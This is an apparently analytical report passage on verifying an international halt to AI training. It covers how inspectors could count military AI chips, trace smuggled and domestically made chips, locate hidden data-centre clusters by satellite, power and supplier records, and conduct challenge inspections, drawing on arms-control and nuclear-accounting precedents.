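The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, let each country monitor a missile plant in the other. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived nearby and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could X-ray part of a missile inside its canister to tell the two types apart. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty allowed 13 years of such inspections.

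The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The monitoring posts at the gates of the two plants gave good evidence about those plants, but could not cover missiles that had already left. In 1990 it emerged that Moscow had passed banned SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing the treaty, and had not listed them. After the posts closed, Russia developed another banned missile. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia about five years after that project began.

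A gate at a defence data centre would be much harder to monitor than the one at Votkinsk, where inspectors could ignore anything smaller than a missile. A technician could carry an H100 out in a rucksack, so guards would have to search people as well as lorries. If the guards came from a rival state, they would see who worked there, when shifts changed and what arrived. Small errors in the running count would also add up over the years. Gate checks make more sense at a chip factory or storage depot, where chips leave in bulk and searches would expose fewer military secrets.

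### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also provide evidence of its location remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge, time its reply, and combine the delays to estimate where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the challenge being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the signal may have taken a long route.

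The method is therefore better at disproving a claimed location than at finding the true one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compares the result to an alibi. In its test, one of 169 responding measurement points seemed to answer faster than the speed of light allows, apparently because its registered location was wrong. Those enforcing an agreement would need to verify the positions of their own servers before accusing anyone.

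Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia's own tracking technology uses the same principle. An owner could disguise a chip's location by delaying its responses or using unusually fast private cables, and a spy could take over one of the servers. The method also doesn't work on chips in crates, because they cannot respond.

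Accounts differ on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

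Even reliable delay checks would suit defence clusters poorly. Many clusters have no connection to the public internet, and a ministry is unlikely to add one so that a rival's servers can locate its chips. The results would also be too coarse to distinguish an air base from a cloud data centre 30 kilometres away. The checks could be more useful for civilian chips. If they regularly place a company's chips roughly where they should be, inspectors can be more confident that nobody has shipped them to a distant base. This makes the ceiling on military holdings more reliable without any check on the military.

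### Moving chips away from sensitive buildings

A ministry that worries about inspectors in its command centre could build a separate hall for its AI chips and let officers use them over an encrypted link, much as cloud customers do. Inspectors would count the chips in the hall without entering the command centre.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues ask states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. As a precedent, they cite START I's ban on basing intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, which made the missiles easier to monitor. They don't regard separation as essential for chips, because many data centres now house both kinds of hardware and the disruption of moving it could outweigh the benefit.

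In some systems, the AI chips could not be moved out separately. El Capitan's processors, for example, combine ordinary computing and AI-capable circuits in a single package. Militaries also need some computing on ships or near the front, where a long-distance link might fail. These machines will often be too small to require registration, but larger ones would need an exception.

The biggest drawback of a separate hall is that it is an obvious target. A cluster in the basement of a headquarters shares the building's guards, air defences and anonymity. If the ministry moves 20,000 chips to a dedicated building and admits inspectors, it protects the headquarters' secrets but reveals where a large part of its AI hardware is. A government would probably accept this for routine work such as translation and logistics before accepting it for intelligence.

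### Which secrets a ministry could keep

A count is least likely to expose what the chips are used for, because inspectors can count hardware without seeing the models, data, users or results, as long as they do not connect equipment to the network. A ministry could also keep most serial numbers secret and disclose only those drawn in the lottery.

Locations could stay secret if inspectors relied on returned chips, but site visits would gradually reveal them. Suppose the ministry has ten defence sites and inspectors visit two each year, chosen at random from the whole list. After five years, they will have seen nearly seven of the ten on average, and the ministry cannot make those addresses secret again. It could build new sites, but that would cost far more than the inspections.

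The total cannot stay secret from the other government, because the purpose of the count is to establish it, and inspectors also need to know how many chips of each model there are. A rival would therefore learn something about the ministry's suppliers and spending whichever method the two sides chose.

A ministry that wanted to reveal as little as possible could declare a confidential yearly total for each chip model, seal a list of individual chips, and send a random sample to a shared depot. Inspectors would visit its sites only if there was a dispute. Most parts of this system exist, but nobody has combined them or tested them against a state that was trying to cheat. The system would verify only how many chips the ministry had. If the halt required inspectors to check what those chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off, they would have to visit the sites, and the ministry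 would lose most of the secrecy the depot had preserved.

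## How many chips could be missing from the books

Inspectors have to rely on the balance to find out how many chips a ministry has left out of its declaration, and the balance can be no more accurate than its figure for deliveries. In the running example, a 4% error in deliveries made the ceiling on military holdings 40% too low. For China, the error in deliveries today could be far larger than 4%.

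### What public research has traced

The best public accounts are Epoch AI's ownership estimates. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten used, about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million chips had no named owner. Chinese customers as a group held 1.12 million of these, and other owners held 3.36 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts that total at about 20 million. A count of physical chips can be very different. CSIS, a Washington think tank, projected in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. Slower chips probably explain much of the difference between China's 4.6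 million and Epoch AI's 1.12 million, though the two groups may also have counted different things. Inspectors need the number of each chip model, so they couldn't use either figure directly in a balance.

Chips that public researchers have not traced are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI says the "other" owners are likely to be smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, firms that buy their own hardware, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so CoreWeave could be running around 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of the "other" group.

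Epoch AI's map of data centres shows how quickly more research can increase the share of chips accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that the mapped sites held 15% of the world's AI chips. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of world capacity across 86 sites, though nobody had revealed hidden chips in the meantime.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is useful as an order of magnitude but weak as a limit, because the uncertainty in the underlying data is larger than a million. Epoch AI's range for the chips Google designs is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that spread alone is larger than China's recorded stock.

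Timing adds a similar error. The world stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about 13 million H100-equivalents must have been added, more than a million a month. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts a chip when the manufacturer delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a company that builds servers. The chip may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later. Moving the cut-off date by a month could therefore add or remove a million H100-equivalents.

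Treaty inspectors could avoid most of these errors. Epoch AI has to infer sales from company revenue and analysts' estimates, but inspectors would have invoices and serial numbers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors could also make quick progress. But Epoch AI's ownership data do not include the chips' locations, and a chip traced to a cloud company might have left its racks.

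### Smuggling and resale

Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million for China covers only chips that Chinese customers bought through official channels, including Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, and at the top of the range, smuggled chips would outnumber legal ones.

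Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to a buyer, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. It then adjusts for false allegations, shipments that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators catch about 25% of the volume, with a range of 10% to 80%, and gives a total of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, and gives about 700,000.

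The 25% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI based the figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its total for known cases is also uncertain, because two of them account for almost nine-tenths of the volume and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

The larger case is against people linked to the server maker Super Micro. Smugglers allegedly replaced the company's equipment with dummies. Prosecutors say $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China.

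Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that sells Chinese firms access to chips in Southeast Asia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equal to only about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Some of them could have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

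Customs records are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. The gap may also include servers from the known cases, so it can be used to check the estimate but should not be added to it.

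Very little of this evidence identifies military buyers. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, for about $1.7 million, while obscuring their ties to military and intelligence bodies. This shows one way armed forces can get chips, but 56 is tiny compared with 660,000, and contracts that buyers choose to publish are not a reliable basis for estimating their other purchases.

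Smuggling distorts national totals more than the world total. Somebody bought each smuggled Nvidia chip from a legitimate seller, so it is probably already in Epoch AI's 20.2 million under another owner. But it would be missing from a count based on official sales to the country where it ended up. Suppose inspectors relied on official sales to China of 1.12 million chips and counted 1 million at civilian sites. They would conclude that the armed forces and any hidden sites had at most 120,000. If smugglers had brought in another 660,000, the real ceiling would be 780,000.

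Inspectors could detect smuggled chips in two ways. If many of the chips were in civilian data centres, the civilian count could exceed recorded deliveries. For example, a count of 1.5 million against recorded deliveries of 1.12 million would show that at least 380,000 chips were missing from the ledger. Inspectors could also look for chips missing from the country they were smuggled out of, as apparently happened at Megaspeed's sites, but Malaysia and Singapore would also have to open their records under the agreement.

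Chinese companies may be more willing to declare smuggled chips than expected, because selling them is not illegal in China. Their main worry would be exposing a foreign supplier to American prosecutors. The United States could reduce that worry by promising not to use a baseline declaration in smuggling cases, although Congress might dislike forgiving people who broke its export controls.

Legal exports are much easier to account for. In 2026 Washington adopted a policy of letting China buy the H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million of them. A million chips with Nvidia invoices would add less uncertainty to a count of China's chips than 100,000 without invoices, though they would give China far more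 computing power.

### Dies ordered through front companies

Smugglers divert finished chips, but a state can also get around export controls one stage earlier by ordering dies, the bare pieces of silicon that become processors after packaging. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 under American export rules. In October 2024, analysts at the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a die made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part, came under suspicion. It denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the US Commerce Department blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. By June 2025, TSMC was under investigation over its work on chips for Huawei, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

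Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, uses two dies and is about four-fifths as fast as an H100 on paper. If every die had worked, two million would have made a million 910Cs, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The true number must be lower because some dies fail during packaging.

TSMC's records of how many dies it made could have been accurate, because the error was in who received them. A ledger that tracked dies only as far as the factory's customer would have missed that error, which is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to follow each chip until someone installs it. Dies can also sit in a warehouse for a year before a packaging plant turns them into chips. If a baseline declaration covered only finished chips, a state could enter the agreement with a large supply of parts and assemble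 them later.

### Factories under the buyer's government

Military chips are hardest to account for when the state that wants to hide them also controls the factory. Suppose a Chinese military institute buys 10,000 Nvidia chips through a dealer in Singapore. TSMC, Nvidia and the server maker all have records of the original sale, and Beijing cannot order them to change those records. If the institute instead buys 10,000 Huawei chips made by SMIC, the designer, manufacturer and buyer are all under Chinese authority. The government could tell all three to keep the sale secret, and no foreign company would have chips unaccounted for.

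SMIC could hide chips without a secret production line by underreporting its yield, the share of dies that work. Chip factories discard many faulty dies, and they closely guard their yields as trade secrets. If a factory made a million dies and 550,000 worked, its managers could report 500,000 and give the other 50,000 to the army. The reported yield would be 50% instead of 55%, a(n) difference too small to look suspicious.

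Foreign sales of high-bandwidth memory still provide one check, because they should limit how many chips Huawei can finish. The check weakens if Huawei has stockpiled memory and disappears if Chinese firms learn to make enough of their own. Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking is technically sufficient to keep new chips under control, and that regulators could stop production as a last resort. But they don't address how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, which is the difficulty with SMIC.

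According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a million H200s is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, so expected output was below 500,000. If the factories under-reported that output by 10%, they would hide up to 50,000 chips in a year. That maximum is a small share of world production, but it is nearly as many chips as the defence ministry in the running example declared in total.

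The problem is likely to grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that export controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC's effort to offer an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. When a Huawei chip replaces an Nvidia chip, part of China's supply moves from foreign records to Chinese ones.

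China could raise the same objection to American factories. Astral Codex Ten names Intel, along with TSMC and SMIC, as a company whose factories can make AI chips. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, and had already agreed to fund secure production there for the Pentagon. But most American AI chips still come from TSMC in Taiwan, so for now the Pentagon has fewer opportunities to hide purchases than the Chinese army would have with SMIC.

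China publishes a national total for AI computing power, but it would not settle how many chips are missing from the books. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic) at the end of June 2025, which equals the rated speed of about 790,000 H100s. That is broadly in line with Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million for legal and domestic chips six months later, given how quickly the stock was growing.

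The ministry's total measures the rated speed of equipment in computing centres. It is not broken down by chip model or owner and does not list the armed forces separately, so inspectors could not subtract anything from it. Outside estimates also vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found so much variability in its own estimate that it called for cloud companies to identify their customers, so the US government could find out how much computing power China uses.

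### Broken, spare and old chips

Even honest owners lose track of hardware. The computing centre mentioned earlier replaced about 0.45% of its advanced Nvidia chips a year. Failures can be much more frequent in a large training cluster. Meta reported that faulty processors interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 148 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the cluster would have lost about 6% of its chips in a year if every fault had destroyed one. Many of those chips probably recovered, so 6% overstates the permanent losses.

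At those two rates, the state in the running example, which has 920,000 chips, would lose between about 4,000 and 56,000 chips a year to failure. The higher figure is almost as large as the ceiling on its military holdings. Under the draft treaty, a chip stays on the books until officials certify its destruction. That rule would account for failures once an agreement is in force, but not for chips that owners threw away earlier. A state could claim that 50,000 missing chips had failed before the agreement, and there would be no destruction certificates to check the claim against.

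Spare chips cause a different error because they appear in the manufacturer's deliveries but not in any data centre. A company may buy a few hundred extra processors to replace failures and keep them in storage, where they add to the residual until someone finds them. Manufacturers also hold stock, and Epoch AI's headline figures leave out chips that Nvidia has made but not sold.

The records are worse for earlier years. Epoch AI's ownership data begin in 2022, have weaker coverage before 2023, and include Google's chips only from 2023. Nvidia launched the A100, the H100's predecessor, in 2020, and Chinese buyers could import it legally until the United States restricted it in 2022. A military laboratory may therefore have A100s that it bought openly from a dealer who has since gone out of business.

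Old chips add less computing power than their number suggests. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s as equal to 126 H100s, so 100,000 uncounted A100s would equal about 32,000 H100s. Since the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, chips sold before that year made up only about a third of it by the end of the year. A halt with a very low compute threshold would still have to account for these old chips.

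### Diverting chips before a deal

These errors come from ordinary commerce and export-control evasion. A government that expected a halt could also prepare for it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast how much computing power China could divert to a secret project before the start of the deal in Plan A, which the group recommends.

The forecast assumes that China starts its covert project a year in advance and runs it competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The group estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, which leaves a 20% chance that the true figure is outside it. The group calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and says many of its own team had different intuitions.

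The word "unambiguous" makes the forecast's test fairly easy to pass. Journalists and investigators have looked into Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips, but the evidence still does not establish where they went. A diversion could attract as much suspicion as this and still count as a success in the forecast.

Two other figures from Plan A are consistent with the range when measured against the world stock in its scenario, about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, which is ten times Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unlocated. The group's median estimate for a secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States would detect it. The resemblance between 1.5% and 1.5 million is a coincidence.

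| Plan A figure | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Secret project assumed in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips the planners do not expect to locate | 1.5% | 3 million |

If the deal began after the start of 2029, the stock would be larger, so 1.5 million would be a smaller share of it. The 98.5% figure seems cautious, since the remaining 1.5% is close to the top of the interval and well above the median.

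The 98.5% does not apply to a halt that began now, because Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000, is about 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The same number would be 0.3% of Plan A's 200 million chips. Much of the apparent improvement would therefore come from growth in legal production, which would not make the smuggled chips easier to find.

Measuring the missing chips against the world stock also makes the problem look smaller than measuring them against China's stock. If Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is right, China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same, 1.4% of the world stock would equal about a sixth of the chips in China, which American inspectors would most want to find.

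### What nuclear accounts have missed

Nuclear accountants have decades more experience than anyone counting chips, and their records still don't exactly match their stocks. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium. The country had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes since 1944. Known uses, transfers and losses should have left about 102.3 tonnes in 1994, but the department had 99.5. The inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes was about 2.5% of all the plutonium produced or acquired. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the missing amount would be enough for about 350 bombs.

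The department did not conclude that anyone had stolen the plutonium. Engineers in the 1940s and 1950s had only rough estimates of how much their reactors made, some had stuck to the inside of pipes and ducts, and more had gone out with poorly measured waste. Chips should be easier to account for, because an inspector can count 10,000 of them without a measurement error. But the plutonium figures came from a government examining its own books, with no rival trying to deceive it. An error of 2.5% in the running example's million deliveries would be 25,000 chips, nearly half of what the ministry declared.

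South Africa is a closer precedent for checking a factory owned by the state under inspection. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that October. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs, started a seventh, and dismantled them all before joining. Each bomb used about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had to find out whether the government's enrichment plant had made more uranium than the inventory showed.

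Inspectors could use physics to test the plant's records, because enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235. The amount that went in had to match the total in the enriched product and the depleted waste. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. After going back through years of operating records, the IAEA concluded in September 1993 that the balance was consistent, given the uncertainties in such data, and that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. This took about two years, even though the government had already given up its bombs and invited inspectors to go almost anywhere.

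Inspectors could run a similar test at a chip factory, because each silicon wafer holds a known number of dies. If a wafer holds 60, 10,000 wafers should yield 600,000 dies, some good and some faulty. An agreement could require SMIC, Intel and TSMC to keep their rejects until inspectors had tested a sample. A manager who reported good dies as faulty would then have to show inspectors that many faulty dies. This would work only for new production, because the factories have already thrown away most of the rejects from the chips that armed forces own today.

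## Whether hidden military clusters can be found

Inspectors may infer from factory records that a state has more chips than it has declared, but they still have to find them. States already search for each other's secret military sites without the other side's help, using spies as well as satellites and other sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. An agreement could add access to power records, equipment suppliers and the bases themselves. The chance of finding a cluster depends mainly on its size and on whether its owner is trying to hide it.

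### What satellites can see

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it usually releases through equipment on the roof or beside the building, so analysts look for this cooling equipment. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, although in China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation. A warehouse can have an equally large roof, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that it will have only lorries and loading areas around its edges.

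Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. A cluster that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs as much cooling equipment as a much larger building normally would. Smaller clusters are harder to tell apart from neighbouring buildings.

| Cluster size | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
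|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

The main test of the 10-megawatt figure is a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. The program might also miss some sites above 10 megawatts outside the sample. If it had found 20 out of 20, for example, it could still miss up to about 14% of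 such sites in general. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic. It considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that analysts may miss even these unless they know where to look. Some of the disagreement may come from assessing different tasks, since recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than finding one among all of a country's industrial buildings.

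Epoch AI's public map relies on this kind of head start. Its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, building permits and earlier databases, then study the images. The map has grown from covering 15% of the world's AI computing power to 44%, which shows what a small group can do with public sources. But Epoch AI was looking for large sites, most of which had left a public trail, so neither percentage measures the chance of finding a hidden one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI also works out a site's power from its cooling capacity, and its estimates of that capacity could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

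Public sources can also sometimes reveal military connections. Strider, a company that sells intelligence, says it has identified 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations, 106 of them operational, and links some of the 207 to the Chinese military. Strider has a commercial interest in these findings, and its list does not show how many sites it missed.

Satellites are better at watching construction than at monitoring finished buildings. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. The developer said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished the foundations. Images of exposed foundations may also indicate how many rows of racks a hall will hold, which the roof later hides. States that expected a halt would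 therefore benefit from saving regular images of each other's bases years in advance. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that secret training under the sea would be feasible only in demanding conditions. It similarly finds that satellites would probably be good at tracking the construction but much worse at finding a completed site.

Thermal images could show whether a finished building is running. SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. It told DataCentreNews UK that they can reveal industrial activity by day or night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Those are the company's own claims, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of data centres to future research.

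More efficient chips will make all these searches harder, because satellites detect power and cooling equipment, not computing speed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, and projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts in late 2028. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt cluster would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and about 23,000 in late 2028. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans research into more efficient AI chips, partly because they would make clusters easier to hide.

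### Electricity and equipment records

An AI cluster may use almost as much electricity at night as during the day, which is unusual for a commercial building. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could search for customers with large, steady loads. A 10-megawatt customer would be easy to find, but a 0.1-megawatt cluster would not stand out among millions of ordinary customers. Even when inspectors found a large load, they could not tell from the load alone that the customer was training AI, because smelters, chip factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

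Electricity records are more useful alongside satellite images. A plain building that draws 10 megawatts, or a small one with huge cooling towers and no obvious purpose, would be worth a visit. But inspectors would need the utility to cooperate, and in China the state owns the largest grid company. A site that generates its own power might not appear in the records.

Equipment suppliers may know about a data centre before it uses any electricity. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private records could reveal a hidden one. An order for enough chillers and transformers for a 10-megawatt site might stand out, but the equipment for a 100-chip cluster would look like routine building work. As with chips, foreign suppliers' records would be the most valuable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI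 Research* adds that financial intelligence could reveal payments to rent chips or hire researchers.

Baker and colleagues regard supplier information, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements to stronger methods, because a capable state could evade each of them. They still see value in forcing a state to evade these checks, because the extra precautions cost money and usually involve more people who might talk.

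### Why military bases are harder to search

A windowless building with armed guards and its own power station would look normal on a military base, though it would attract attention in a business park. Armed forces also have long-standing reasons to build underground. Chinese state media reported in 2009 that the country's missile forces had dug more than 5,000 kilometres of tunnels. Satellite photographs can show a tunnel entrance and the excavated rock beside it, but not whether the tunnel is for missiles, a command post or servers. Even underground, a large cluster has to release its heat, but other bunkers need cooling and ventilation too.

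Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph buildings from the side, but they need permission to enter a country's airspace. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's entire territory, including military bases. The host could restrict a flight for safety reasons but not to protect military secrets. China never joined, the United States left in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, so a training halt would need a new agreement on flights.

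Ground sensors can pick up vibration from fans and pumps, even from an underground site. But someone has to place them nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them a way to confirm a suspicion rather than search a country.

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal anything the agreement covers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar rules in 1972, but those rules did not require either country to change its existing construction practices. If a halt included the same exemption, an army that already kept its computers underground could argue that building another bunker was existing practice.

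Chips in storage would be even harder to find, because they give off no heat and use no power. In their servers, 10,000 H100s take up about 200 cubic metres without packaging, roughly the space inside three large shipping containers. A satellite cannot tell those containers from others on a base. Inspectors would have to rely on the production ledger, informants and physical searches until the army installed the chips and switched them on.

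Koopmanschap and Barten note that independent methods are more effective in combination. If the chances of finding a cluster with three independent methods are *a*, *b* and *c*, then

*chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).*

If three methods independently had chances of 50%, 40% and 30% of finding a hidden cluster (these figures are invented), the chance that at least one would find it is 79%. If the cluster were on a closed base, and that cut each chance to 10%, the combined chance would be 27%. The methods may also fail together, because an underground site with its own power supply is harder to find from space and doesn't appear in the utility's records.

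Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that their owners are actively concealing, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also warn that there is little research on deliberate concealment. A cluster of 10,000 would need about four years to reach a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only days to reach the lower limit in the draft treaty. A search that misses a cluster of this size could therefore be good enough to enforce the higher limit but far too weak for the treaty's.

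### Inspecting a base at short notice

Satellites and informants may identify a suspicious building, but inspectors usually have to go inside to find out what it contains. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member request a challenge inspection. If the coalition's governing council approves the request by consensus, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member can watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the agreement.

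The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the 108 hours possible under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the consensus rule makes an inspection easier to block. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Under the draft treaty, a government with a seat on the council could presumably veto an inspection of its own base. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that search warrants come from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. That would remove the veto over individual searches, but the host's military would still control access to the base.

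The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country unless the council changes the number. This protects armed forces from constant searches, but it means inspectors can't investigate many false alarms. Suppose a program searches images of 100,000 large buildings, one of which contains a hidden cluster. It flags that building, but also one in every 1,000 of the others. Inspectors would have about 101 suspects, and 20 random visits would give them a 20% chance of reaching the right one that year. They would need power records or human sources to shorten the list first.

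A dispute over Parchin, an Iranian military complex, shows how long a refusal can last. The IAEA asked in early 2012 to visit a building there where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and satellite images later showed demolition and earth-moving at the site. In September 2015 Iran let its own technicians collect samples while the agency monitored them. The IAEA reported that the work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to establish what had happened there.

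Inspectors at Parchin, an Iranian military site, could look for traces of uranium, but chips leave nothing comparable behind once removed. An empty hall with heavy power cables and industrial cooling would suggest that a cluster had been there, but it wouldn't show how many chips the cluster had or what they were used for. Even if inspectors found the chips, managed access would let the host cover unrelated equipment, and the inspectors would need to see only enough to establish that an undeclared cluster was there.

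The draft makes the inspection an obligation, so a refusal would be a violation even if the army were only protecting unrelated secrets. Other members would have to decide whether to punish a refusal as severely as a hidden cluster.

### Using secret intelligence

Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They would leave spying to governments, partly because an international body with its own spies would create new risks for every member.

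North Korea was an early test of how inspectors could use this kind of information. In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to contain nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme and refused to let inspectors examine them. In February 1993 the agency showed the American images to its board in a closed meeting, and the board demanded access.

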